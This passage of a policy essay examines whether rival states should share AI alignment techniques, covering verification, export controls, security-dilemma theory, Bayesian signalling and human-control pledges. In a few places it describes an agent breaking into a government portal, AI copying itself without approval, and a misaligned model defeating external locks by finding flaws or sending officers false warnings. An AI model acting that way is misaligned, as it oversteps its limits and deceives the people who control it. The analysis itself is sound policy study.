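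American business in China illustrates the capability risks, although it had nothing to do with safety. Joint ventures with American firms significantly helped the Chinese technology industry, including its chipmakers, to catch up. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI around the world.

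Bucknall and colleagues then consider four areas of research in the light of these risks.

| Area | Example | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Confirms a claim without improving the model, though inspectors may see other secrets |
| Shared protocols | Common rules for reporting AI incidents | Sets down what both sides already know, though states may bend the rules in their own favour |
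| Infrastructure | Shared computing power or research software | Has many uses, including the development of more capable AI |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon | May reveal sensitive knowledge about national security |

They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for rivals, though they do not tell governments to avoid the other two.

Rivals can cooperate on verification with relatively little risk because it usually checks a claim that one side has already made. Confirming that a developer trained a model on a data set it has already named reveals much less than finding out what data it used. The paper compares this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others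 would be able to see.

Cooperation on verification can still carry risks. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, might uncover properties of the system that its developers did not know about. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also notice how the owner guards it. A state that helps to write the verification software could hide a flaw in it that later lets the state pretend to comply. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

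A bigger difficulty is that much of the technology is immature. Formal methods are badly underdeveloped for language models and for agents that deal with people, and secure ways to check how chips are used are at an early stage. Rivals could safely work on these methods together, but they could not yet rely on most of them.

Protocols are closer to what RAND had in mind. The participants write down procedures they agree on, so they need not reveal anything the others do not already know. They might agree on what counts as an AI incident or when a model is too dangerous to release. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, worked on the interim international scientific report on AI safety, published in May 2024.

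States sometimes use standards against each other in trade. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese organisations promoted international telecommunications standards that suited them, then enforced those standards on foreign companies in China. The researchers consider this the exception, and note that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

One of their suggested protocols would set common standards for protecting a model's weights from theft, which could be awkward for a rival. Better protection would keep a missile-command model from terrorists, but also from the rival's spies, who might want to know what the model could do.

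Infrastructure is harder to contain because it has many uses. A cluster of chips that runs safety experiments can also train a weapon. But sharing infrastructure makes a rival's progress easier to notice, since both sides use the same system. Some software is also fairly harmless to share, such as the general testing platforms that Britain and Singapore have built.

Evaluations have the problem that RAND described, since a good test of a dangerous ability can also be used to train an AI in that ability. The questions can also reveal knowledge. A test of whether an AI could help someone make a biological weapon has to include the steps that matter, so a foreign partner who reads it learns which steps the testers consider important.

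Both RAND and Bucknall and colleagues therefore favour work that does not change the model. A reporting rule or a way to count chips, for example, does not make the missile command's model more obedient. This keeps the military risk low but leaves open whether a state should ever share an alignment technique.

### Weighing the benefits as well

Bucknall and colleagues assess the risks of cooperation and leave the specific benefits to later research, but a state has to weigh both. In the earlier illustration, the neighbour would lose 60 if the rival subdued it and 100 in a disaster that harmed everyone. Suppose the neighbour could offer the rival either a training method that makes AI more obedient or a shared protocol for reporting incidents.

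| What the neighbour shares | Chance of a shared disaster | Chance that the rival subdues the neighbour | Change in the neighbour's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 20% | None |
| A reporting protocol | 9.5% | 20% | Falls by 0.5 |
| A training method, with a small military benefit | 6% | 25% | Falls by 1 |
| The same method, with a large military benefit | 6% | 30% | Rises by 2 |

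The protocol is the safer offer, because it cannot make the neighbour worse off. But the training method prevents far more accidents, so it is the better offer if its military benefit is small. Nobody can measure that benefit or the number of accidents prevented well, and a cautious government might choose the protocol for that reason alone.

### Would the rival find the technique anyway?

RAND argues that a lead of even a few months over China could be important, especially if AI progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. It sees some truth in the objection that secrecy only delays China's highly skilled researchers, who will sooner or later discover most of what American researchers know.

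If the rival would find a technique on its own in a year, sharing it now brings both the harm and the benefit forward by a year. During that year, the neighbour faces a stronger opponent but a lower risk of accidents. The objection that the rival would soon find the technique anyway is therefore a weaker argument for sharing than it first appears, because it makes the decision less important without changing whether the harm or the benefit is larger.

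Which techniques a state shares matters if its rival would find some much sooner than others. Developers have strong commercial reasons to make models follow complicated instructions, so the rival will probably learn to do this without help. It may take far longer to find a way to detect hidden misalignment, because customers do not see the problem and may not pay to have it detected. If so, the state gains most by sharing the safety methods that its rival would otherwise neglect.

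### How much is already public?

A government also cannot keep a technique secret from a rival once developers have published it. OpenAI and Anthropic both described their versions of RLHF in detail in 2022, including the number of prompts and the form of the penalty, so any engineer can read how they work.

But publication may transfer less knowledge than it seems to. Ding's account of PALs suggests that complex technology depends on skills that people pass on by working together. A paper on RLHF gives the objective, but it may not explain how to choose raters, notice that a model has begun to exploit the reward, or decide when to stop training. If these skills matter a great deal, a state would help its rival much more by sending experienced engineers to the rival's laboratory than by publishing another paper. Nobody has shown how far this holds for AI, where a team can often learn by rerunning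 experiments.

Ding's argument also suggests that some help would be impractical even between willing governments. To improve the missile command's model directly, foreign engineers would need access to its weights and to examples of the orders it has to follow. The command would be very unlikely to allow this, and it would also have reason to fear that the engineers might leave a backdoor.

### Accidents that harm both sides

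The best argument for sharing is that some accidents cross borders. OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian government portal from the United States, and a military system that made a similar mistake in a crisis could start a war. Bucknall and colleagues argue that a state could reasonably share a method that reliably stops an AI from copying or improving itself without human approval, if sharing it lowers the overall risk and reveals no secrets.

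The rival has its own reasons to prevent such accidents, since they would probably hurt it too. Help therefore makes the most difference when the rival wants to be careful but does not know how. If it knows how to test its model properly but skips the tests to save time, a better test will not change much. The neighbour would do more good by giving the rival less reason to hurry.

### China's draft export controls

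Governments can also restrict safety techniques by law, but few of the existing rules help much in deciding whether to help a rival. Bucknall and colleagues found that academics and companies have to check their partners against sanctions lists and their technology against export control lists, but that these procedures rarely consider the details of a particular technology.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with permission (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, in four groups: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register before they sell or license any of the technologies to a foreign party.

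None of the four groups is for alignment or safety. The examples officials publicised concern attack and defence. In Xinhua's interview with a commerce ministry spokesperson, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the examples are AI that writes and mutates malicious code, which the draft would ban from export, and AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, which it would restrict. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds that the ban would cover agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure and core government work, as well as the core technology of large models trained on the country's most sensitive data.

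An alignment method could still fall under the rules as part of a technology they cover. If a Chinese company developed a way to make a defence agent follow orders, it might be unable to sell the method without also selling technology from the banned agent. Whether a particular method is covered depends on the technical descriptions in the annex to the announcement.

Much ordinary safety research would probably be exempt from the controls or easy to license. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. It promises automatic licences for releasing AI technology as open source, for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards. These exceptions would cover many of the shared protocols that Bucknall and colleagues recommend. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports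 that the draft also does not restrict access to Chinese models through programming interfaces, so foreign researchers could keep testing those models from abroad.

The spokesperson said that the controls were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, that they targeted no particular country, and that China wanted to work with others on the risks of proliferation and loss of control. AsiaOne describes the draft as China's latest move to limit the transfer of tools it considers vital to national security and to competition with Washington. Both descriptions may be accurate. The draft suggests that a government can separate military AI from shared safety research, but it does not place the difficult cases, such as a better way to make any agent obey, in either category.

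### What a lock does that alignment does not

PALs are a reassuring precedent partly because a lock does not help a missile find its target or make the warhead more powerful. If anything, it makes the weapon slightly less dependable in war, because the code might not arrive. Intent alignment, by contrast, addresses both halves of Feaver's dilemma. A well-aligned launcher model does not fire without an order, and it also carries out the order better when one comes.

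Suppose the missile command has an automated launcher that sometimes fires by mistake and often bungles a real order. The figures below are again illustrative.

| | Chance that it fires without an order in a crisis | Chance that it carries out a real order |
|---|---|---|
| **As it is now** | 2% | 70% |
| **With a coded lock** | 0.1% | 69% |
| **With better alignment** | 0.1% | 95% |

A lock and better alignment give the neighbour the same protection against accidents, but better alignment also makes a deliberate attack much more effective, whereas a lock makes one no more likely to succeed. A lock can still make the neighbour less safe if the command responds by keeping more launchers ready to fire, as Feaver feared, but alignment can have that effect too. So the American decision to help the Soviet Union is a weaker argument for sharing alignment techniques than for sharing locks.

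Some AI safeguards are more like locks. A device outside the model could block any launch order that lacked a valid code from a human officer. Another could cut the model's power if it tried to reach a forbidden network. The neighbour could describe such devices in a document, as the United States could with the first PALs, and the command could build its own without showing anyone its model. The devices would add little to the command's ability to attack.

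Such locks would also protect the neighbour less as AI becomes more capable. A warhead does not try to get past its lock, but a strong misaligned model might look for a flaw in the device, or send the officer a convincing false warning so that the officer enters the code. To prevent that, the command would need to align the model, which means training it not to try to get past the lock.

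## What can a state learn from a rival's safety progress?

A state has reason to welcome anything that makes a rival's accidental launch less likely, whether a lock on the weapons or better alignment. But most safety progress is poor evidence of what the rival intends to do with its AI, because a government that plans to attack wants obedient AI at least as much as one that only wants to protect itself.

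### Jervis's two variables

In Jervis's theory, the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying an opponent's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. To judge this, Jervis asked how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its opponent spends on forces that could attack, and whether a state with a given set of forces does better by striking first or by waiting.

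The other variable is whether outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If they can, peaceful states can recognise one another by what they buy and get some warning when a neighbour starts preparing to attack. A fortress on a border is fairly easy to classify because it can't move, but many weapons are harder to classify. Even anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, can support an attack. Jervis pointed out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover its troops.

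| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | The most dangerous case. Peaceful states acquire the same forces as aggressors, and all have reason to strike early. | States still alarm one another, but each can protect itself without threatening the others much. |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | Peaceful states can recognise one another, but an aggressor may still succeed. | The safest case. Peaceful states can protect themselves and show that they are doing no more than that. |

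### Where intent alignment fits

Intent alignment can help attack or defence, depending on how many failures a state can tolerate when doing each. A state that wants to disarm its neighbour can tolerate almost no failures. In the earlier example of an attack on 200 launchers, raising the chance of destroying each one from 99% to 99.9% would raise the chance of destroying them all from about 13% to 82%. The neighbour needs only a few surviving launchers to retaliate, so it gains much less from making its own launchers equally reliable.

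In a cyberattack, the defender may be the one that can't afford a mistake. Suppose the neighbour uses AI to secure 1,000 machines, and the rival needs to find only one that is still open. With 99.9% reliability per machine, the neighbour has a 37% chance of securing them all. With 99.99%, it has a 90% chance. The rival can keep trying until something works, so it has less need for a reliable AI. (Both calculations assume that failures are independent.)

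Nobody knows which kind of contest will matter more, and governments may act on a mistaken guess. Jervis noted that European leaders before 1914 thought attackers had the advantage, but trench warfare soon proved them wrong.

Alignment is easier to place on the other variable, because a model that obeys for defensive purposes looks just like one that obeys for offensive purposes. Satellite photographs can reveal a missile silo but not what a model's principal wants. Even an inspector with full access to the missile command's model would learn only that it follows orders, whether the orders are to hide the launchers or to fire them. Alignment therefore belongs in the upper row of the table. Some of the limits a government might add to an aligned system, such as a device that disables a missile if it crosses the border, belong in the lower row.

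### Working out what the evidence is worth

Suppose the neighbour thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival is aggressive, meaning that it would use a decisive advantage to subdue others. The neighbour then learns that the rival is spending heavily on alignment. If 90% of aggressive states and 80% of defensive ones would do the same, Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

P(aggressive | spending) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.33

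Out of 1,000 such rivals, 300 would be aggressive, and 270 of them would spend heavily. Of the 700 defensive rivals, 560 would too. So 270 of the 830 heavy spenders, or about 33%, would be aggressive. That is only slightly more than the 30% of all rivals who are aggressive, so the neighbour has learned almost nothing about what the rival wants.

Now suppose the rival accepts a burdensome restraint on its forces that only 10% of aggressive states but 50% of defensive ones would accept. Then 30 aggressive and 350 defensive rivals would accept it, so the neighbour's estimate of the chance that the rival is aggressive falls to about 8%.

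| What the neighbour observes | Aggressive states that would do this | Defensive states that would do this | Estimated chance that the rival is aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy spending on alignment | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| No heavy spending on alignment | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Acceptance of the restraint | 10% | 50% | 8% |
| Refusal of the restraint | 90% | 50% | 44% |

Evidence about a rival's intentions is reassuring only if an aggressive state would be less likely than a defensive one to produce it. Alignment research may cost billions, but the expense alone is not reassuring, because an aggressive state would gladly pay it too.

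With these numbers, a rival that neglects alignment looks slightly more peaceful, although its AI may be more likely to cause an accident. A rival's refusal to accept restraint is worrying but not conclusive, since half of all defensive states would refuse too. A foreign analyst might count the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's two limits as such a refusal, though the Pentagon was also trying to keep a supplier from controlling its operations.

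The neighbour could also go wrong by counting similar evidence repeatedly. If it treated ten announcements of alignment projects as independent, its estimate would climb from 30% to 58%. But a government that funds one project will probably fund others, so the tenth announcement adds very little new evidence.

The percentages are invented, and the result also depends on the starting estimate. A neighbour that first put the chance of aggression at 70% would still put it at 32% after seeing the rival accept the restraint.

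Safety progress can alarm the neighbour even if it reveals nothing about the rival's intentions, because it makes the rival more able to act on them. Suppose an aggressive rival had a 40% chance before the spending of getting an AI it could use to subdue the neighbour, and better alignment raises this to 70%. The overall danger rises from 12% to about 23%. Only about two points of that increase come from the neighbour's changed view of the rival's intentions.

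### American statements

Some Americans openly present alignment as a way to beat China. In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal published *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?* by Judd Rosenblatt, the head of AE Studio, and Cameron Berg, one of its research directors. Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) argue that alignment research makes AI more capable, so whoever solves alignment problems "builds more capable systems and wins the race." They want the Pentagon to demand AI that is "reliably steerable toward American strategic objectives".

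They propose that the government pay for alignment research that companies neglect, require such research in large Pentagon AI contracts, and open special zones on federal land for AI research with alignment requirements. Some of the research, such as work on shutdown procedures that a model cannot get around, would help prevent accidents. But they also want models whose objectives stay stable during long autonomous operations, which would be just as useful in an attack. A reader in Beijing could find support for seeing the plan as accident prevention or as military preparation.

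Official American documents use more cautious language. According to CNAS, the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan recommends investing in breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims for an "AI-first" fighting force and accepts some risk of imperfect alignment. In the 2026 defence act, Congress told the Pentagon to develop standard ways of assessing AI models and to set up a senior committee on advanced AI policy.

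These documents show that the US government wants AI it can control and intends to use it in war. They do not show what kinds of war it has in mind. Most governments with a capable AI industry would probably want the same things.

### Chinese statements

Rosenblatt and Berg also report that Chinese policy has called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI since the national AI plan of 2017, and that Chinese military strategists stress that systems must remain under operational command. They conclude that Beijing, unlike many American policymakers, understands that alignment research speeds up progress in AI.

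The policy language does not establish that conclusion. A government might want controllable AI because it fears accidents, because its army wants dependable weapons, or because it wants to control what its citizens read. It could have any of these reasons without believing that alignment improves capability. The essay also mentions an $8.2 billion fund that China launched in January 2025, but the fund is for the AI industry in general. The essay does not name any of the strategists.

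Official Chinese statements express both ambition and worry. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes the latest five-year plan, which gives AI a central place and calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development." A 2021 Chinese position paper on military AI warned that the technology could deepen "strategic miscalculation", undermine trust and escalate conflicts. Lonergan adds that China considers AI a possible danger to the regime and the party. So when Chinese officials call for control over AI, they may partly mean control by the party. Meanwhile, according to CNAS, the Chinese army has been looking to use language models in its command and intelligence systems.

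An American analyst reading these statements has much the same problem as a Chinese analyst reading the American ones. Both governments want controllable AI and plan to use it militarily, but an analyst can't tell from either fact whether the rival is an aggressor or is afraid of one.

### Documented and assumed reactions

The claim that a state's progress on alignment alarms its rivals is mostly a prediction about how governments ought to react. In the best documented Chinese reaction, the military researchers who linked DeepMind's Go-playing program to American state power were responding to its skill at the game, not its obedience.

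The clearest documented reactions to a rival's safety work come from Americans. Rosenblatt and Berg, whose company has a stake in alignment funding, treat China's interest in controllable AI as a reason for the United States to compete. RAND, a research organisation, warned in 2025 that sharing some safety techniques could make China a stronger competitor. Neither the company nor RAND speaks for the US government.

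American officials have publicly emphasised a different danger. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His concern was what people do with Chinese AI rather than how well China can control it.

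Analysts who expect powerful AI to provoke governments also disagree about how far those governments would go. Patell and Guest observe that estimates of the chance of preventive war, in which a state attacks to stop a rival from gaining an advantage, range from quite high to very low. Most of this work is based on states' incentives, so it can explain why a government might fear aligned AI but cannot show that any government already does.

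### The human-control pledge

In 2024, President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden applied the language of human control to nuclear weapons. Two meetings in late 2026 extended that language to AI more broadly.

*‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that at the White House on 24 September, Xi called for safeguards while President Trump resisted limits on AI. Lonergan compares the two governments' accounts. China's stated that "AI must be kept under human control." The American account announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on the technology's benefits and risks, with another exchange due by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" rather than AI.

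Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report attributed this call for human control only to Xi, but said both sides had agreed on a planned action programme for the wider relationship. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hold back innovation.

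Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. That same week, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

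Bessent's wording leaves unclear how involved a human must be. In the missile command, an officer might approve every launch, or might approve a campaign on Monday and leave the model to choose 200 targets and fire at them through the week. A human is involved in both cases. It is also unclear which military actions count as major, and whether a cyberattack on a power grid would.

Even a strict version of the pledge would reveal little about whether a rival is aggressive. A leader who plans to conquer a neighbour also wants human control, because he would be the one who holds it. If 95% of aggressive states and 95% of defensive ones would sign, the neighbour's estimate of the chance that its rival is aggressive stays at 30%. A defensive state might even have more reason to refuse, since it may want a system that can retaliate if a surprise attack kills its leaders.

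Intent alignment would make the pledge easier to keep, since a model that does what its commanders want is less likely to start a war on its own. If both governments kept the pledge, each would have less reason to fear that the other's AI would attack without an order, but the pledge would not protect either of them from an attack that the other's leader ordered.

The neighbour would also struggle to check whether the rival was keeping its word. A missile that an officer approved looks the same on radar as one that a model fired by itself. Lonergan points out that the September agreements have no means of verification or enforcement. She considers them confidence-building measures and compares them with those of the Cold War. Such measures are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

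The incident channel could be better evidence than the pledge. If the missile command's model broke into the neighbour's network and the rival reported it within hours, the neighbour would have less reason to assume an attack. An aggressive rival could report a deliberate intrusion as an accident, so one such message would prove little. Repeated disclosures of faults the neighbour had not noticed would be stronger evidence, because the rival could easily have kept those faults secret and an aggressive state would probably be less willing to reveal them.

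### Why paying a price may not reassure anyone

Governments often try to prove their intentions by making a sacrifice. Patell and Guest use a simple game to examine whether this could work for a state about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. The state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It can send a signal, and its adversary then decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the state gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

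Suppose a preventive war would cost each side 30, and exploiting the advantage would be worth 100 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. Suppose also that the adversary will attack unless the state pays a fee up front. A restrained state would pay up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would pay up to 130, because it avoids the war and also gains 100 later. An aggressive state can match any fee a restrained state would pay, so the adversary learns nothing from the payment.

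Money for alignment research is even weaker evidence than this fee, because the state gets something it wants in return. Patell and Guest consider research that helps AI systems follow a model specification, a document that sets out how a developer wants a model to behave. They think such research would have limited value as a signal unless the government also publicly committed itself to restraint, because developers and governments want the research anyway.

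A penalty that the state incurs only if it attacks works differently. If the penalty is more than 100, even an aggressive state does better by leaving its advantage unused. Both types of state would accept the penalty to avoid a war, so the adversary learns nothing about the state's type from its acceptance. The adversary's estimate stays at 30%, but the adversary is safer because an aggressive state no longer has a reason to attack. A commitment can therefore protect an adversary by changing what its rival will later want to do, even when it gives the adversary no new information about the rival.

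Acceptance separates the two types, as in the earlier example of a costly restraint, only if an aggressive state finds the commitment worse than war. Patell and Guest show that this could happen if the penalty were very large and the state thought it more dangerous to leave its advantage unused than to fight immediately. It might think so if it expected its adversary to build equally powerful AI.

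In practice, it is hard to find a penalty large enough to make a state keep its promise. A state with very powerful AI might become so rich that a fine that looks enormous today would hardly matter. Damage to its reputation might not matter either, because other countries could no longer punish it, and its own voters might not mind a broken promise to an enemy.

Intentions can also change. Suppose the neighbour's estimate that the rival's government is aggressive has fallen to 8%, but there is a 20% chance that a defensive government will become aggressive, or lose power to an aggressive one, before the rival gains its advantage. The chance of facing an aggressive government at that point is about 26%, close to the original 30%.

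### Limits on use

Patell and Guest also propose limits on what the US government could do with powerful AI. Unlike alignment research, these limits would rule out some military options. The table applies several of their ideas to any rival.

| What the rival does | Effect on its military options | Why an aggressive state might do it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for research on making models follow instructions | Widens them | It wants obedient AI. |
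| Publishes a rule that its models must respect other countries' sovereignty | Narrows them slightly | It can change the rule or use a model without it. |
| Requires its legislature to approve a first strike | Narrows them if legislators know about the attack in time | It expects approval, or plans to call the attack something else. |
| Keeps many of its AI chips in a country that could seize them | Makes an attack more costly | It expects to manage without the chips or to take them back. |
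| Builds weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack | Narrows them a great deal if it has few other weapons | It has other weapons in reserve or knows how to fool the sensors. |

American law illustrates the problem with legislative approval. Presidents have often used limited force without asking Congress first, reporting to it within 48 hours. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation before a significant conflict, which it defined as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An AI-run first strike might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and end within hours. Covert operations are even harder to supervise, because the president can limit reports about them to a few leading members of Congress.

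A state that puts its chips abroad can still use them remotely for as long as it behaves. But if it is strong enough to defeat its adversary, it might also be strong enough to recover the chips. It would have to act against the adversary and the host country at once, since the host could destroy the chips as soon as the attack began.

Weapons that fire only in response to an attack would come closest to making defence distinguishable from offence, Jervis's second variable. The missile command could fit its launchers with sensors that unlock them only after enemy missiles have landed. But the rival might fake an attack to unlock its own launchers, and the neighbour might hide a real one to keep them locked. A limit on where a missile can fly is simpler, because the device enforcing it only has to work out its own position. Either way, the neighbour would need to know that the rival was not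 building unrestricted weapons somewhere else.

Powerful AI also makes every limit easier to get around. A model that refuses to plan an attack might still help invent technology that makes an attack possible, or help build a new model without the restriction. Some attempts to reassure a rival could backfire. If the Pentagon revised its rules on autonomous weapons to reassure China, Chinese analysts might conclude that the Pentagon was planning a new weapon.

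Because of these weaknesses, Patell and Guest recommend combining several limits. Suppose a rival accepts three, each of which 60% of aggressive states and 90% of defensive ones would accept. If the three decisions were independent, the neighbour's estimate of the chance that the rival is aggressive would fall from 30% to about 11%. It would fall much less if an aggressive state that was willing to fake one limit would usually fake all three.

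Better verification would make such limits more convincing. CNAS recommends developing cryptographic methods that let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing trade secrets, and suggests the United States could use them to give other countries credible assurances. Proof that the missile command's model had learned to obey would not calm the neighbour. The neighbour might be reassured if the missile command could prove that every copy contained a working restriction on first strikes, but nobody can yet provide such proof.

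The limits may only need to last until the neighbour can build comparable AI. If it expects to do that within five years, a restriction that the rival cannot remove for five years could be enough to make waiting safer than war.
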